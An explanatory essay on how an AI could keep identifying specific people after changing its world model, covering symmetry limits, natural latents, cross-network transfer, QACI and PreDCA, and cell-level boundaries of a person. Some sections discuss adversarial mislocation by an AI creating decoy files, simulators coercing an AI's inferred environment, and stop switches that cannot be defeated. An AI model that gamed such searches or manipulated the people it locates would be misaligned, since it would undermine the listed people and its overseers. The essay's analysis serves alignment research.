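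There is a more basic problem, which would remain with unlimited computing power. Suppose that exchanging the two bodies makes no difference to the new model. Let $P$ be the matrix that exchanges them in every state. Exchanging twice changes nothing, so $P$ is its own inverse, and the symmetry means that $P T_1^x P = T_1^x$ for every action and $A_1 P = A_1$. If $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ are the correct maps, the maps that confuse Ben with Carl are $\phi P$ and $P\phi^{-1}$. The divergence between two matrices doesn't change if someone reorders the rows or the columns of both in the same way, so the four parts of the total become

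$$\begin{aligned}
D(T_1^x \,\|\, P\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi P) &= D(PT_1^xP \,\|\, P\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi P) = D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)\\
D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi P) &= D(A_1P \,\|\, A_0\phi P) = D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi)\\
D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi P\,T_1^x P\phi^{-1}) &= D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1})\\
D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1P\phi^{-1}) &= D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})
\end{aligned}$$

Every part is the same as before, so the swapped map scores exactly as well as the right one. The same is true if the symmetry is in the old model. Translating there and back doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the second swap undoes the first.

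The search can give a misleading result. Suppose the twins Ben and Carl take turns minding a shop, and on any day there is a 10% chance that they change over. The old model has two states, "Ben is in the shop" and "Carl is in the shop", and the new one has "body 1 is in the shop" and "body 2 is in the shop". The only sensor is a camera, which shows the same face either way. The correct map and the swapped map both score 0, the best possible. A map that gave each twin probability one half would reflect that the AI can't tell which map is correct, but it would score about 2.1 bits, which is worse. So the search returns a completely definite map that has an even chance of being wrong.

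Suppose the shop door also has a fingerprint lock. It reports print A 99% of the time when Ben opens it and 1% of the time when Carl does, and the new model predicts the same rates for bodies 1 and 2, respectively. The correct map still scores 0. Under the swapped map, each of the four columns of the observation matrices diverges by $0.98 \times \log_2 99 \approx 6.5$ bits, for a total of about 26 bits, so the lock breaks the tie.

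The observation must distinguish the twins in both models. If the old model contained no information about which print was Ben's, the lock would separate body 1 from body 2 without connecting either to a name, and the two maps would again score equally. The difference must also be large enough for the AI to learn it reliably. If the lock reported print A 51% of the time for Ben and 49% for Carl, the swapped map would be worse by only 0.005 bits, which errors in the estimated probabilities could easily hide. Ben's entry includes fingerprints and dated positions to provide a large difference.

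### The same obstacle in matching networks

Mathematicians have studied a closely related problem called graph alignment. Given two copies of a network, with the labels removed from one, the task is to work out which node is which. The symmetry argument also applies here. *Exact alignment recovery for correlated Erdős-Rényi graphs* (2017) points out that if some rearrangement of the nodes leaves a network unchanged, combining it with the true matching gives another matching with no errors, so nobody can be sure of recovering the original. *Attributed Graph Alignment* (2021) covers networks of users who also have attributes, and applies the argument to pairs of users with exactly the same connections. If such pairs are likely to exist, no algorithm can guarantee a perfect match.

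*Information-Theoretic Limits on Exact Subgraph Alignment Problem* (2026) cites a result that a network with random links almost certainly has no symmetry if the average number of links per node is comfortably above the natural logarithm of the number of nodes. For 8.3 billion people the logarithm is 22.8, so a few dozen acquaintances each would be enough to make everyone's position unique. If the average is below the logarithm, some nodes have no links, and any two of these can be swapped without changing the network. Human relationships aren't random, though. Ben and Carl are adults with different friends and jobs, so an AI that modeled their relationships could tell them apart. Newborn identical twins have the same parents, siblings and nurse, so their positions in the network may be identical.

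The same paper describes cases in which an algorithm can find the right set of nodes but can't tell which is which within the set. For a list, that would mean finding all the right people but not knowing which entry belongs to whom. As with a swap of Ben and Carl, that does harm only if the entries hold something personal.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) found the same pattern in small neural networks that learned arithmetic in two languages. The paper tested whether each number in one language aligned with the same number in the other. With addition alone, alignment between individual numbers stayed near chance, even though the models used closely overlapping internal structure for both languages. Adding subtraction aligned zero and little else. Training the models to find the larger of two numbers, which depends on numerical order, aligned numbers broadly. The paper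 also predicts that entities with little data will align less reliably. On a list of everyone alive, those would be infants and people without documents.

Matching by structure can also fail without any exact symmetry, because the best-scoring map may not be the correct one. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) tested a method that matches two collections of data by their internal geometry, without any known pairs. For English and Chinese sentences, the correct matching scored better than the alternatives found by matching pairs of encoders. For molecules and their written descriptions, the score did not favor the correct matching. An AI that relied on structure alone would therefore need some reason to think that the score would favor the correct matching for people, as it did for the sentences.

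### When a translation must exist

De Blanc's method searches for a map but doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be certain that its concepts will translate into someone else's model, whatever that model is.

Wentworth and Lorell consider two models that predict the same probabilities for two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent (unobserved) variables. A latent variable satisfies mediation if the observations are independent once its value is fixed, and redundancy if either observation alone is enough to work out its value. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable with both properties a natural latent. Temperature is a natural latent for two separated samples of a gas in equilibrium. Either sample is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is fixed, the detailed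 motion of the molecules in one sample gives no further information about the other.

Their first theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. To apply it to the list, pick a listed person at random. Let $X_1$ be an image of their irises, $X_2$ a set of their fingerprints, and $N$ their name. Suppose that each record alone reveals the name, so $N = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Let $\Lambda$ be the latent variables of the new model, and suppose they account for everything the two records share, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is fixed. Then $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are also independent once $\Lambda$ is fixed. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies, so each value of $\Lambda$ allows only one name. Even if the new model contains only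 particles, its variables determine who the person is.

The conditions need only hold approximately. If the latent variables leave $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits of shared information unexplained, and each record leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the name, then

$$H(N \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where $H(N \mid \Lambda)$ is the average uncertainty about the name that remains once the new model's variables are known. Suppose the new model describes a town in terms of households and has no variables for the people in them. It can't explain why an iris image and a set of fingerprints keep pointing to the same member of a family of four. The two records then share 2 bits that the model doesn't account for, and the name remains uncertain by 2 bits. An AI can test for this kind of failure by checking whether its new model leaves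 any agreement between records of the same person unexplained.

The second theorem applies when the old model's latent variable satisfies mediation. That variable is guaranteed to have a translation into every new model that satisfies mediation and makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ if and only if it also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is necessary because a new model could use $X_1$ itself as its latent variable, since $X_1$ trivially accounts for everything it shares with $X_2$. The old variable can be translated into that model only if $X_1$ alone determines it. The same argument applies to $X_2$.

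If the only records of Ben are his genome and his position at noon, only his position distinguishes him from Carl, so the guarantee doesn't cover him. He needs two records that are each enough to identify him, such as his fingerprints and his position.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem shows that a function from the new variables to names exists, but it doesn't provide the function. Someone still has to work out which configurations of particles go with "Ben", and the theorem doesn't show how hard that is. If the new model's latent variable is just a copy of the iris image, it determines the name only because the image already did, and the model may contain nothing that corresponds to Ben's body.

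Wentworth and Lorell's result requires the old and new models to make the same predictions about the two observations, but the models may differ about everything else. This leaves room for the new model to predict better, which is usually why an AI adopts one. For example, the result still applies if the new model is better at predicting illness but makes the same predictions about iris images and fingerprints. It doesn't apply if the old model treated every pair of irises as unique and the new one includes people who share a pattern.

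The bound is also an average, which can be very small while many people remain unidentifiable. Suppose an AI reads names out of its new model and gets 0.1% of them wrong. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the remaining uncertainty with an error rate $p$ and $K$ candidates is at most

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) + p\log_2(K-1)$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $K = 8.3$ billion, this is $0.0114 + 0.0330 \approx 0.044$ bits per person. Identifying someone takes 32.95 bits, so the AI has more than 99.8% of the information it needs, even though it has misidentified 8.3 million people.

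Reasoning from a small uncertainty to a small number of errors is even less reassuring. If each of two records names the wrong person 0.1% of the time, $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is at most 0.044, and the theorem guarantees only that the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.089 bits, even when mediation is perfect. An average of 0.089 bits could mean that 8.9% of people are in the position of Ben and Carl, with two equally likely candidates each, while everyone else is identified with certainty. The AI's best guess would be wrong for half of that 8.9%, about 370 million people.

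Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. Almost all of that comes from the roughly 6% of coins that are nearly fair, for which the uncertainty is close to a full bit. For a list of people, the AI therefore needs to know the uncertainty for each entry as well as the average.

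### Carrying readers between trained networks

Researchers have transferred internal concepts between real neural networks, mostly by fitting a linear map. They give both networks the same inputs, record the numbers each produces internally, and find the matrix that best converts one network's numbers into the other's. This replaces de Blanc's search with a set of known pairs, so the symmetry problem arises only for things the paired inputs don't distinguish.

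Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used three language models from different companies, with 8 to 12 billion parameters each. They fitted maps between pairs of models on 12,800 ordinary texts that both had processed, then used the maps to carry probes from one model to another. A probe is a simple formula for detecting whether a concept is present, here whether an answer is true or a review is positive. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so chance is 50%. The models' own probes scored 96–98%. Across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, the carried probes kept 81–91% of the advantage over chance of the target model's own probe. If that probe scored 97%, the carried probe would score about 88–93%. On a stricter scale that doesn't compress high scores, the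 carried probes kept 65–79%.

Directions transferred less well when used to change a concept. When the researchers used one model's direction to push another model toward the concept, it had between 44% and 93% of the effect of the second model's own direction. An AI might therefore be able to recognize something in its new model but still have trouble reasoning about changes to it, which it would need to do to extrapolate someone's wishes.

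Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between smaller and larger models of the same family. Going from the small model to the large one and back raised the small model's prediction error by less than 1%, while the reverse round trip raised the large model's error by up to 13%. Moving a list from a cruder world model to a richer one is therefore easier than the reverse.

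Both of these experiments translated categories, such as "true" or "positive review". The theory of ontology translation in Lang and Forré (2025), *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, also translates categories, using a linear map from one set of features to another. Even a perfect translation of "person" into the new model would not tell the AI which of the 8.3 billion people are on its list.

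*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) comes closer to individuals. It transferred facts about particular countries, such as their capitals, from a language model trained on English to models trained separately on French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. A fitted rotation succeeded in 66–85% of cases, compared with 76–98% for transfers within one model. Countries are individual things, but both models were trained on a great deal of text about each one, which is true of very few people on the list.

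The best evidence about individual people comes from face recognition. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) took pairs of independently trained networks that each turn a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. They fitted a linear map from the first network's numbers to the second's on 70% of the people in a collection and tested it on the other 30%. For each converted photograph, they checked whether the closest match in the second network was the same person. With the map, it was the same person on average 97% of the time for networks built for faces and 71% for general-purpose ones, compared with less than 3% without it.

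So an old face template is more useful after an upgrade than the Aadhaar experience suggests. The AI can convert Ben's old template without new photographs of him, because it can learn the map from photographs of other people that both networks have processed. But the tests were small, as 30% of the largest collection is about 3,200 people. When Rubab and colleagues fitted the map on one collection of photographs and tested it on another, accuracy was still 95% for face networks but fell to 39% for general-purpose networks and about 4% for the worst pair. That pair started from a network trained to find the outlines of objects, a task that gives little training in telling faces apart.

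They also measured how often the converted template passes a threshold that accepts 1% of strangers. On the new collection, the right person passed 88% of the time for face networks and 38% for general-purpose ones. On a list of everyone alive, that threshold would accept 83 million strangers. A converted template could therefore narrow the search, but identifying the person would require another record.

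Developers can also plan for the change before it happens. *FaceNet* (2015) describes training a new face network so that its templates stay comparable with those of the old one. Comparing new templates with old ones was more accurate than using the old network alone, but less accurate than using the new one alone. Nobody has shown that this works for a whole world model, and the constraint could make the new model worse at its main task. But training this way lets developers test the link between the two models while they can still change either.

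Errors accumulate with repeated translation. If each ontology shift misidentifies a different 0.1% of entries, ten shifts would leave about 1% wrong, or 83 million people. The AI can avoid this by returning to the anchor records after every shift and searching for each person again, using the translated pointer only as a hint about where to start.

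## Searching the new model for each person directly

Going back to the anchor records after every ontology shift is practical only if the programmers can write one search program and rerun it on each new model. The program has to look for something that any good model of the world will contain, because the programmers don't know what categories the AI will use. Researchers have suggested looking for particular pieces of data, the people who could have prevented the AI's creation, and patterns of matter that behave as if they wanted something.

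### Finding a file inside a physical state

Leake and Persson, of the alignment group Orthogonal, designed a search for data as part of a plan called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). In QACI, a person reads a question in one computer file and writes an answer in another. The AI's goal depends on what that person would have answered if the first file had held a different question. The AI must therefore find both files in a model of physics and calculate what would follow from changing the question. Like the anchor records, a file is a string of bits, so it is easier to specify than a diamond or a person.

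Their location function starts from a known bitstring $b$ and considers pairs of programs. Program $f$ takes a complete physical state of the world, $\omega$, and splits it into the bitstring and everything else, which they call $\tau$. Program $g$ puts the two back together, and it can insert a different string $b'$ of the same length. For example, $f$ might read the memory of a particular laptop out of a description of quantum fields, and $g$ might produce a description of the same world with something else in that memory. A pair counts only if $f$ recovers exactly what $g$ inserted, for every possible string. Simplifying their notation, each pair has the weight

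$$W(f,g) = K(f,g)\cdot\delta(\omega)\cdot \operatorname*{average}_{b'}\left[\frac{S(\omega,\, g(b',\tau))}{R_f+R_g}\right]$$

$K$ is higher for simpler programs. In a version that Leake and Persson sketch, each extra bit of program length divides $K$ by four, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. $R_f$ and $R_g$ are the running times of the two programs. $S$ measures how much of their past the original and altered worlds share, which favors small, local changes to the file. $\delta$ is the weight of the state $\omega$ in the period the AI is searching, and it falls as the state gets further from the starting point. The function doesn't depend on the size of $\tau$, so it doesn't favor small worlds.

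For each pair of programs, the function keeps only the state with the highest $\delta$ among those that contain the string. Leake and Persson added this rule so that an attacker couldn't capture the location by making more copies of the file later. But the rule compares only states that the same pair of programs can read. A copy on another machine may need a different pair, and the function then compares that pair with the others by total weight.

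How much the time weighting helps depends on where the search starts. Leake and Persson make $\delta$ inversely proportional to the square of the number of computing steps. Suppose those steps are proportional to elapsed time. If the search starts at the beginning of the universe, 13.8 billion years ago, a copy made 1,000 years after the original has about one part in seven million less weight than the original. If the search starts one day before the original, the same copy has about 130 billion times less weight than the original. QACI similarly locates a large body of observations first, then searches their future for the question. The compilers of a list could likewise make one distinctive record just before the anchor date and search for everyone else's records from there.

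For Ana, $b$ would be one of her anchor records, such as the raw output of the machine that sequenced her genome. Separate searches can share information, so the AI has to describe the archive's storage format only once. Picking out one of 8.3 billion records then takes about 33 more bits. Raw output also matters because a cleaned-up genome could be exactly the same string for Ben and Carl, and the function would then return the same location for both entries. The random errors in raw data make the two strings different.

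The string also has to be long. Suppose the compilers used Ana's 12-digit identity number, which is about 40 bits. Some 40-bit code will turn the states of any 40 atoms in a wall into that number. A pair of programs that includes this code can read Ana's number off the wall and write any other number into it, so it passes the test. It might outweigh the pair that reads the real register. With a million random bits, the code would be about a million bits long, so a pair that included it would have negligible weight.

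In a naive mislocation, such as reading a number off a wall, the programs find the wrong thing, and inserting another string produces garbage. In an adversarial mislocation, an agent arranges its surroundings so that the search finds what the agent wants. The agent could be a distant alien civilization or the AI itself, which might fill its future with copies of the file that are very easy to locate. One defence is to consider only files from before the AI first ran. That suits a list if the compilers finish it before they start the AI.

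No computer could finish the full calculation, which covers every possible program and every possible starting state of the universe, so the AI would have to estimate the result. The new model must also be detailed enough to contain the file. If it describes a town only as a set of households, it contains no hard drives, and the total weight is close to zero. The AI can at least tell from the low weight that the file is missing.

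### From the file to the person

QACI's search stops at the file, but the AI needs to find the person whose body the file describes. Changing the file in the model shows only what would happen afterwards. Ana's influence on the file came before the file existed, so the AI has to work backwards from the file to her.

One way to do this is to take the state of the world shortly before the machines recorded Ana, replace the contents of some region at random, run the model forward and see which of her records change. The table shows what the AI should find.

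| What the AI alters | Photograph | Genome data | Position log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's body | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| The camera | Changes | Same | Same |
| The sequencing machine | Same | Changes | Same |
| Her mother's body, years earlier | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Her mother's body, with Ana's held fixed on the anchor date | Same | Same | Same |

Using several records rules out the devices. Holding Ana's body fixed rules out her ancestors, because they affected the records only through her. A technician is harder to rule out, since a labeling mistake could change all three records. But a technician's choice between loading Ana's sample and Ben's can account for only one bit of the genome data, whereas Ana's DNA accounts for up to about 6 billion. The AI should therefore look for the region that explains the most about all of the records together.

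This test separates Ben from Carl even if the only record is a genome. Ben's file came from his body alone, so altering his body changes the data in the file and altering Carl's doesn't.

The method needs a model that can predict how a camera or a sequencing machine would respond to a body that never existed. It would also locate Ana only roughly, because changing her shirt changes the photograph too, and the AI would still have to decide which cells are hers.

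### Finding people by their part in the AI's creation

Vanessa Kosoy's protocol PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) needs no records. It rests on a theory of agents from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to a way of representing uncertainty about probabilities themselves. In this theory, a hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and the output of every possible program. Two hypotheses may describe physical states in completely different terms, but they refer to the same programs, so programs give the AI a vocabulary that stays fixed even if atoms turn out to be made of something else.

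The bridge transform calculates which programs the universe runs under a given hypothesis. Roughly, a program is running if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. For example, if a computer has checked whether a number is prime, the opposite result would have changed what appeared on its screen.

The AI then has to work out which running programs are agents. To score a program against a possible goal, let $p$ be the probability that a random policy would serve the goal at least as well as the program does. If $p$ is 1 in 1,024, the program scores $-\log_2 p = 10$ bits. The AI then subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal. Without that subtraction, even a table would count as a highly capable agent, because it perfectly serves the goal of being exactly that table.

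An agent is a precursor of the AI if the agent could have followed some policy under which the AI's program would never have run. An engineer who could have deleted the code is a precursor, and so is a manager who could have canceled the project. The AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, since that hypothesis probably describes a simulation run by someone hostile. Then it decides which of the remaining precursors are human and acts on a combination of their goals.

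The definition has trouble with a hypothesis that already includes the engineer building the AI, because imagining that the engineer didn't build it contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also checking vaguer versions of the hypothesis, in the hope that one of them leaves open whether the engineer builds the AI.

A bigger difficulty is that every human who ever lived, and perhaps some hominids, may count as a precursor. So Kosoy proposed a way to single out the AI's user. If the AI displays one of 256 symbols at random, someone who reads the symbol correctly gets 8 bits of information about what the AI did. By imagining such random actions, the AI can work out what it could influence after it starts and what could influence its own observations by some later time $t$. Physicists call these two regions causal cones. A person in both can receive a signal from the AI and send one back by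 time $t$. The user at the keyboard can do this within seconds, whereas an engineer who reads the logs the next morning needs a day. The AI takes the user to be the precursor who can do this soonest. It still has to check that the candidate is a precursor, because otherwise it could build a new agent beside itself and treat that agent as the user.

PreDCA identifies the relevant people by the programs that were running before anyone switched on the AI. Kosoy points out that even taking the humans apart wouldn't change which programs those were. The AI therefore lacks the reason to manipulate people that it would have if it inferred their goals from their later behavior. A list's anchor date gives similar protection, as long as the AI treats each person's state on that date as evidence it can't improve by changing the person.

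### Objections and a revision

A critic of PreDCA argued that the bridge transform doesn't detect running programs. Consider one program that searches for a proof that a mathematical theory is inconsistent and another that searches for a model of the theory, which would show that it is consistent, so at most one of them can succeed. Suppose a computer runs only the second. A different output from the first would still imply a different output from the second, and so a different world. The first program therefore counts as running although no computer runs it.

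The critic then imagined a person who receives an electric shock if a computer finds an inconsistency, and a program that reports whether the person screamed. A computer that ran only the search for a model would give the same information about the scream. Would that computer contain a person in pain? Kosoy replied that a real person produces many outputs besides the scream, and the universe would have to contain information about those as well, so finding one fact that depends on Ana's mind isn't enough to find her.

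In another exchange, the critic suggested that someone simulating the AI's world could change tiny details in it to interact with the AI faster than the simulated user did. Kosoy answered that a convincing simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, including the user's reactions to the AI. If those reactions took slightly longer, the user would still be within the time limit. She was more concerned about a simulation that contained only a copy of the user too crude to count as an agent. The critic also doubted that any procedure could search so many hypotheses without letting a hostile one through. Kosoy replied that some cryptographic protocols resist every attack in a vast space of possible ones, and that she hopes to turn her arguments into a similar theorem. The critic accepted that the variety of attacks doesn't rule out a defence.

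The original theory also had a monotonicity requirement: it allowed only goals for which running an additional program never makes things worse. An AI based on it therefore could not treat anyone's suffering as bad in itself. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions without that requirement. This matters for an AI that acts on people's wishes, because people often wish for something not to happen. Even with the new definitions, the AI needs a way to tell which program is Ana's.

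### Why a role is not a list

PreDCA finds whoever was in a position to stop the AI. If Ben worked at the company that built it and Carl was a fisherman who couldn't have stopped it, the AI would find Ben. If Carl had taken the job instead, the same definition would correctly have found Carl. The AI wouldn't find a newborn baby, who can't prevent anything, but it might find a founder who died years before the anchor date and whom the compilers deliberately left off their list.

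The membership also changes from one AI to the next, because a successor has different precursors. In Kosoy's later version, everyone within the time limit counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis without exactly one user. If Ana, Ben and Carl all shared the keyboard, the AI would discard the true description of the world.

A role is a better way to find the programmers, because an AI that needs to ask them what its goal refers to needs to find whoever wrote its code, whether or not a name or photograph matches. The people who compiled the list are likely to be precursors too. An AI that had lost its way in the archive could find them by their role, follow their actions forward to the files they made, and trace those files back to Ana.

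### Reading wishes off a region of the world

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) wanted to state preference utilitarianism for a world that consists only of physics, with no separate list of agents. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. His method uses neither records nor roles. He used a cellular automaton, a simple model world made of cells that each have one of a fixed number of values, with a rule that turns the present state into the next.

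He calls the contents of a finite set of cells at one time a structure. To work out what a structure wants, he imagines that someone chose it in order to maximize some utility function $u$, which gives a value to every possible history of the world. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each $u$:

$$P(u \mid \text{str at } i) = \frac{P(\text{str at } i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(\text{str at } i)}$$

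Here $i$ is the time step. The prior, $P(u)$, is higher for simpler utility functions. The likelihood, $P(\text{str at } i \mid u)$, is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximize $u$ would have picked this structure. The structure's welfare is the sum of all possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability.

Take a region of three cells with two possible values each, which can hold eight patterns. Suppose that two of these patterns serve some goal equally well and the other six don't serve it at all. Give that goal a prior of 0.2 and complete indifference a prior of 0.8. If the region holds one of the two good patterns, the probability that it has the goal is

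$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2 + 0.125 \times 0.8} = 0.5$$

If four patterns had served the goal equally well, the probability would be only one third. A structure gets credit for a goal only if few others would have served it as well.

The formula requires a set of cells and a time as inputs. Oesterheld doesn't need to know which sets of cells are people, because he adds up the welfare of every finite region at every moment and expects the irrelevant regions to be mostly indifferent. But a world of 1,000 cells has about $10^{301}$ regions, and if Ana's body occupies 100 cells, about $10^{271}$ of them contain her whole body. Ana together with a nearby chair has much the same wishes as Ana alone, so the sum would count her many times. A list needs one region per person, and the formula doesn't determine which region that is.

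The method can also attribute wishes to things that probably have none. A region of $N$ two-valued cells holds any given pattern with probability $2^{-N}$ if the chooser is indifferent. The goal "hold exactly this pattern" makes the pattern certain, but has a prior probability of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the number of bits needed to describe the pattern. The odds in favor of that goal over indifference are therefore roughly $2^{N-K}$ to one. They are about even for a disordered pattern, but for 100 identical cells that take 20 bits to describe they are $2^{80}$ to one. The method would therefore attribute to an ordinary crystal a strong preference for being a crystal. Oesterheld himself warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

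An AI could run the method in reverse and look for the region whose inferred wishes match those Ana put on record. But this would again identify her by a description, which someone else might fit better, especially if Ana had changed her mind. The method is more useful for working out what she wants after the AI has found her. Even then, Oesterheld notes that the formula is impossible to compute exactly, that applying it to the real world requires information about every particle, and that the likelihood depends on what counts as a rational choice, which is unsettled.

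### The cause of the picture

If the new model represents causes explicitly, the AI can use a simpler definition. The programmers could define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, and Ana as whatever caused her photograph. This doesn't work with the arbitrary programs that AIXI considers, but it could work with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that specifies which variables influence which others from one moment to the next. This approach still fails if the network has no natural way to represent the world and just simulates another program that does.

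The AI must find the most probable cause of its data, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that someone else might be able to control what that cause is. Rolf Nelson had earlier suggested a less general version of this. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how a superintelligence somewhere far away could simulate many AIs that our AI can't tell apart from itself. If there are 999 of these and our AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, it believes with 99.9% probability that it is in a simulation and that the simulator decides what caused its data. The most probable cause of Ana's photograph would then be whatever the simulator had put there, perhaps an agent that wants what the simulator wants.

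Making the records longer doesn't help. Suppose Ana's record contains 100 random bits. The real world had a probability of $2^{-100}$ of producing those bits, and a simulator that picks bits at random has the same probability for each simulated AI. The two factors cancel, and the odds are still 999 to 1. The QACI preference for early files doesn't help either, because the simulated file exists in a different world with its own history. Leake and Persson considered designing the AI's goal to give little weight to worlds where a simulator had taken over, since the AI could affect little of the future there, but they weren't sure this would work.

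Yudkowsky's article, also titled *Probable environment hacking*, gives three conditions under which we should expect the attack to succeed. The AI must reason about what causes its sensory data. It must think it likely that distant superintelligences care about what happens here and use a logical decision theory, meaning that they consider how their choices correlate with other agents' predictions of them. And its goal must depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, as the goal of any AI with a list does. The harm comes from the AI expecting the simulations, so the simulators might not have to run any, and would prefer not to.

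Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, raised an early form of the problem for attempts to specify a human mathematically. If the definition relies on simulating the person, an agent that can alter the simulated environment can control the result. He thought that measuring complexity differently might solve some of these problems but probably not all.

One reply is that the AI should act as if it were in the real world, because the real AI has far more influence on the future than the simulated ones do. That is a good reason if the AI already knows what it wants, but here it is still finding out whose wishes to act on, and the simulators are interfering with that search. The AI could ignore every hypothesis that involves a simulation, but then someone would have to define "simulation" precisely enough to exclude those hypotheses and keep the true one.

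Christiano made a related argument about the universal prior, the idealized rule that AIXI uses to weigh programs by simplicity. People who have studied this argument disagree about how serious it is. Cole Wyeth had been skeptical of it, reasoning that if good reasoning really does imply that we might be in a simulation, then we should believe that too, and there is no attack. He partly gave up that view in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* expresses doubt that the argument makes sense at all.

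Yudkowsky mainly advises keeping any AI that isn't meant to run everything by itself from thinking about distant superintelligences. He also suggests alarms that go off if it starts to, and at least one check that depends on a direct signal. If pressing a switch stops the AI regardless of who it believes pressed it, simulators can't defeat the switch by changing the AI's beliefs. The switch doesn't help the AI identify Ana's body, but people in the real world can use it to stop an AI that has settled on the wrong one.

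## Deciding which cells and particles make up a person

Suppose the AI has searched its new model and found the region of space that best explains Ana's photograph, genome data and position log. The region contains her body, her clothes and the air in her lungs. In the old model "Ana" was a single object, so nobody had to specify where she ended. The new model contains cells, so the AI has to decide which of them are hers, even at a single moment, noon on the anchor date.

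### Which cells are Ana's

In *The human cell count and size distribution*, Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues (2023) estimated that a 70 kg man has about 36 trillion cells, including 29 trillion red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus. They estimated 28 trillion cells for a 60 kg woman and 17 trillion for a 10-year-old child, and warned that counts for a given cell type often differ two- to fourfold between studies. In *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells in the Body*, Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016) had estimated 30 trillion for a man and 21 trillion for a woman.

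They also found about 38 trillion bacteria in the man and 44 trillion in the woman, nearly all in the colon. If the AI counted every living cell inside Ana's skin, about two thirds of "Ana" would be bacteria. She would also lose 11 to 15 trillion cells with each bowel movement, which removes a quarter to a third of the colon's contents. Yet all the bacteria in a man's body weigh only about 0.2 kg. A list of cells would also leave out the fluid and minerals between them, which make up about 24 kg of a 70 kg man.

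Counting only the cells with Ana's genome as hers excludes the bacteria, but also her red blood cells, which have no nucleus and so no copy of the genome. Sender and colleagues call it "a question of definition" whether to count red blood cells as cells at all.

Pregnancy creates a different problem for the rule, because cells cross the placenta in both directions. Chua, Quilang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Key Questions and Challenges in Microchimerism Biology*, report that a child's cells can survive in the mother for decades and turn into almost any type of cell, including neurons. The mother often has about one of these cells per million of her own. In a woman with 28 trillion cells, that would be 28 million of the child's cells, or several million if the ratio applies only to cells with a nucleus. *Microchimerism and pregnancy complications with placental dysfunction* cites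 a finding of cells with a Y chromosome, presumably from sons, in women's blood 27 years after they gave birth. Chan, Gurnot and colleagues (2012), in *Male Microchimerism in the Human Female Brain*, found male DNA in the brains of 37 of 59 women at autopsy. Their test could not detect cells from daughters.

If Ana has a son, a few of her neurons may carry his genome. A strict genome rule would exclude those neurons from her and might even assign them to him. In rare cases the error would be much larger. *In Situ Breast Cancer and Microchimerism* describes two women whose blood cells were roughly 27% and 80% male, perhaps because each had a twin brother who died early in the womb and left blood-forming cells in her body. If the compilers had taken the second woman's genome from a blood sample, most of the DNA in her entry would be someone else's. Sampling a second tissue, for example with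 a cheek swab, would at least alert them to the discrepancy.

The genome rule also fails for Ben and Carl. If Carl had given Ben a kidney, its cells would match both entries. A better rule is to count the cells that a body supplies with blood and uses as part of itself. By that rule, the kidney is part of Ben and the son's neurons are part of Ana. The boundary is still imprecise, because skin cells come loose gradually and a cell in the lining of the gut can be partly detached.

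### The problem of the many

Suppose the AI has applied a sensible rule for which cells are part of Ana, and only 1,000 cells remain doubtful. Each could be included or left out, so there are $2^{1000}$ candidate bodies, or about $10^{301}$, all with the same brain. Singling out Ana among everyone alive takes 33 bits, and singling out one of her candidate bodies would take 1,000 more. Her entry doesn't contain those bits, and the compilers didn't have a particular candidate in mind.

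Philosophers call this the problem of the many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* traces it to a 1980 paper by Peter Unger and the 1980 edition of a book by P. T. Geach, and illustrates it with a cloud. A cloud thins out at its edges, so many slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud. If all of them are clouds, the sky contains millions where we see one, and if none is, there is no cloud.

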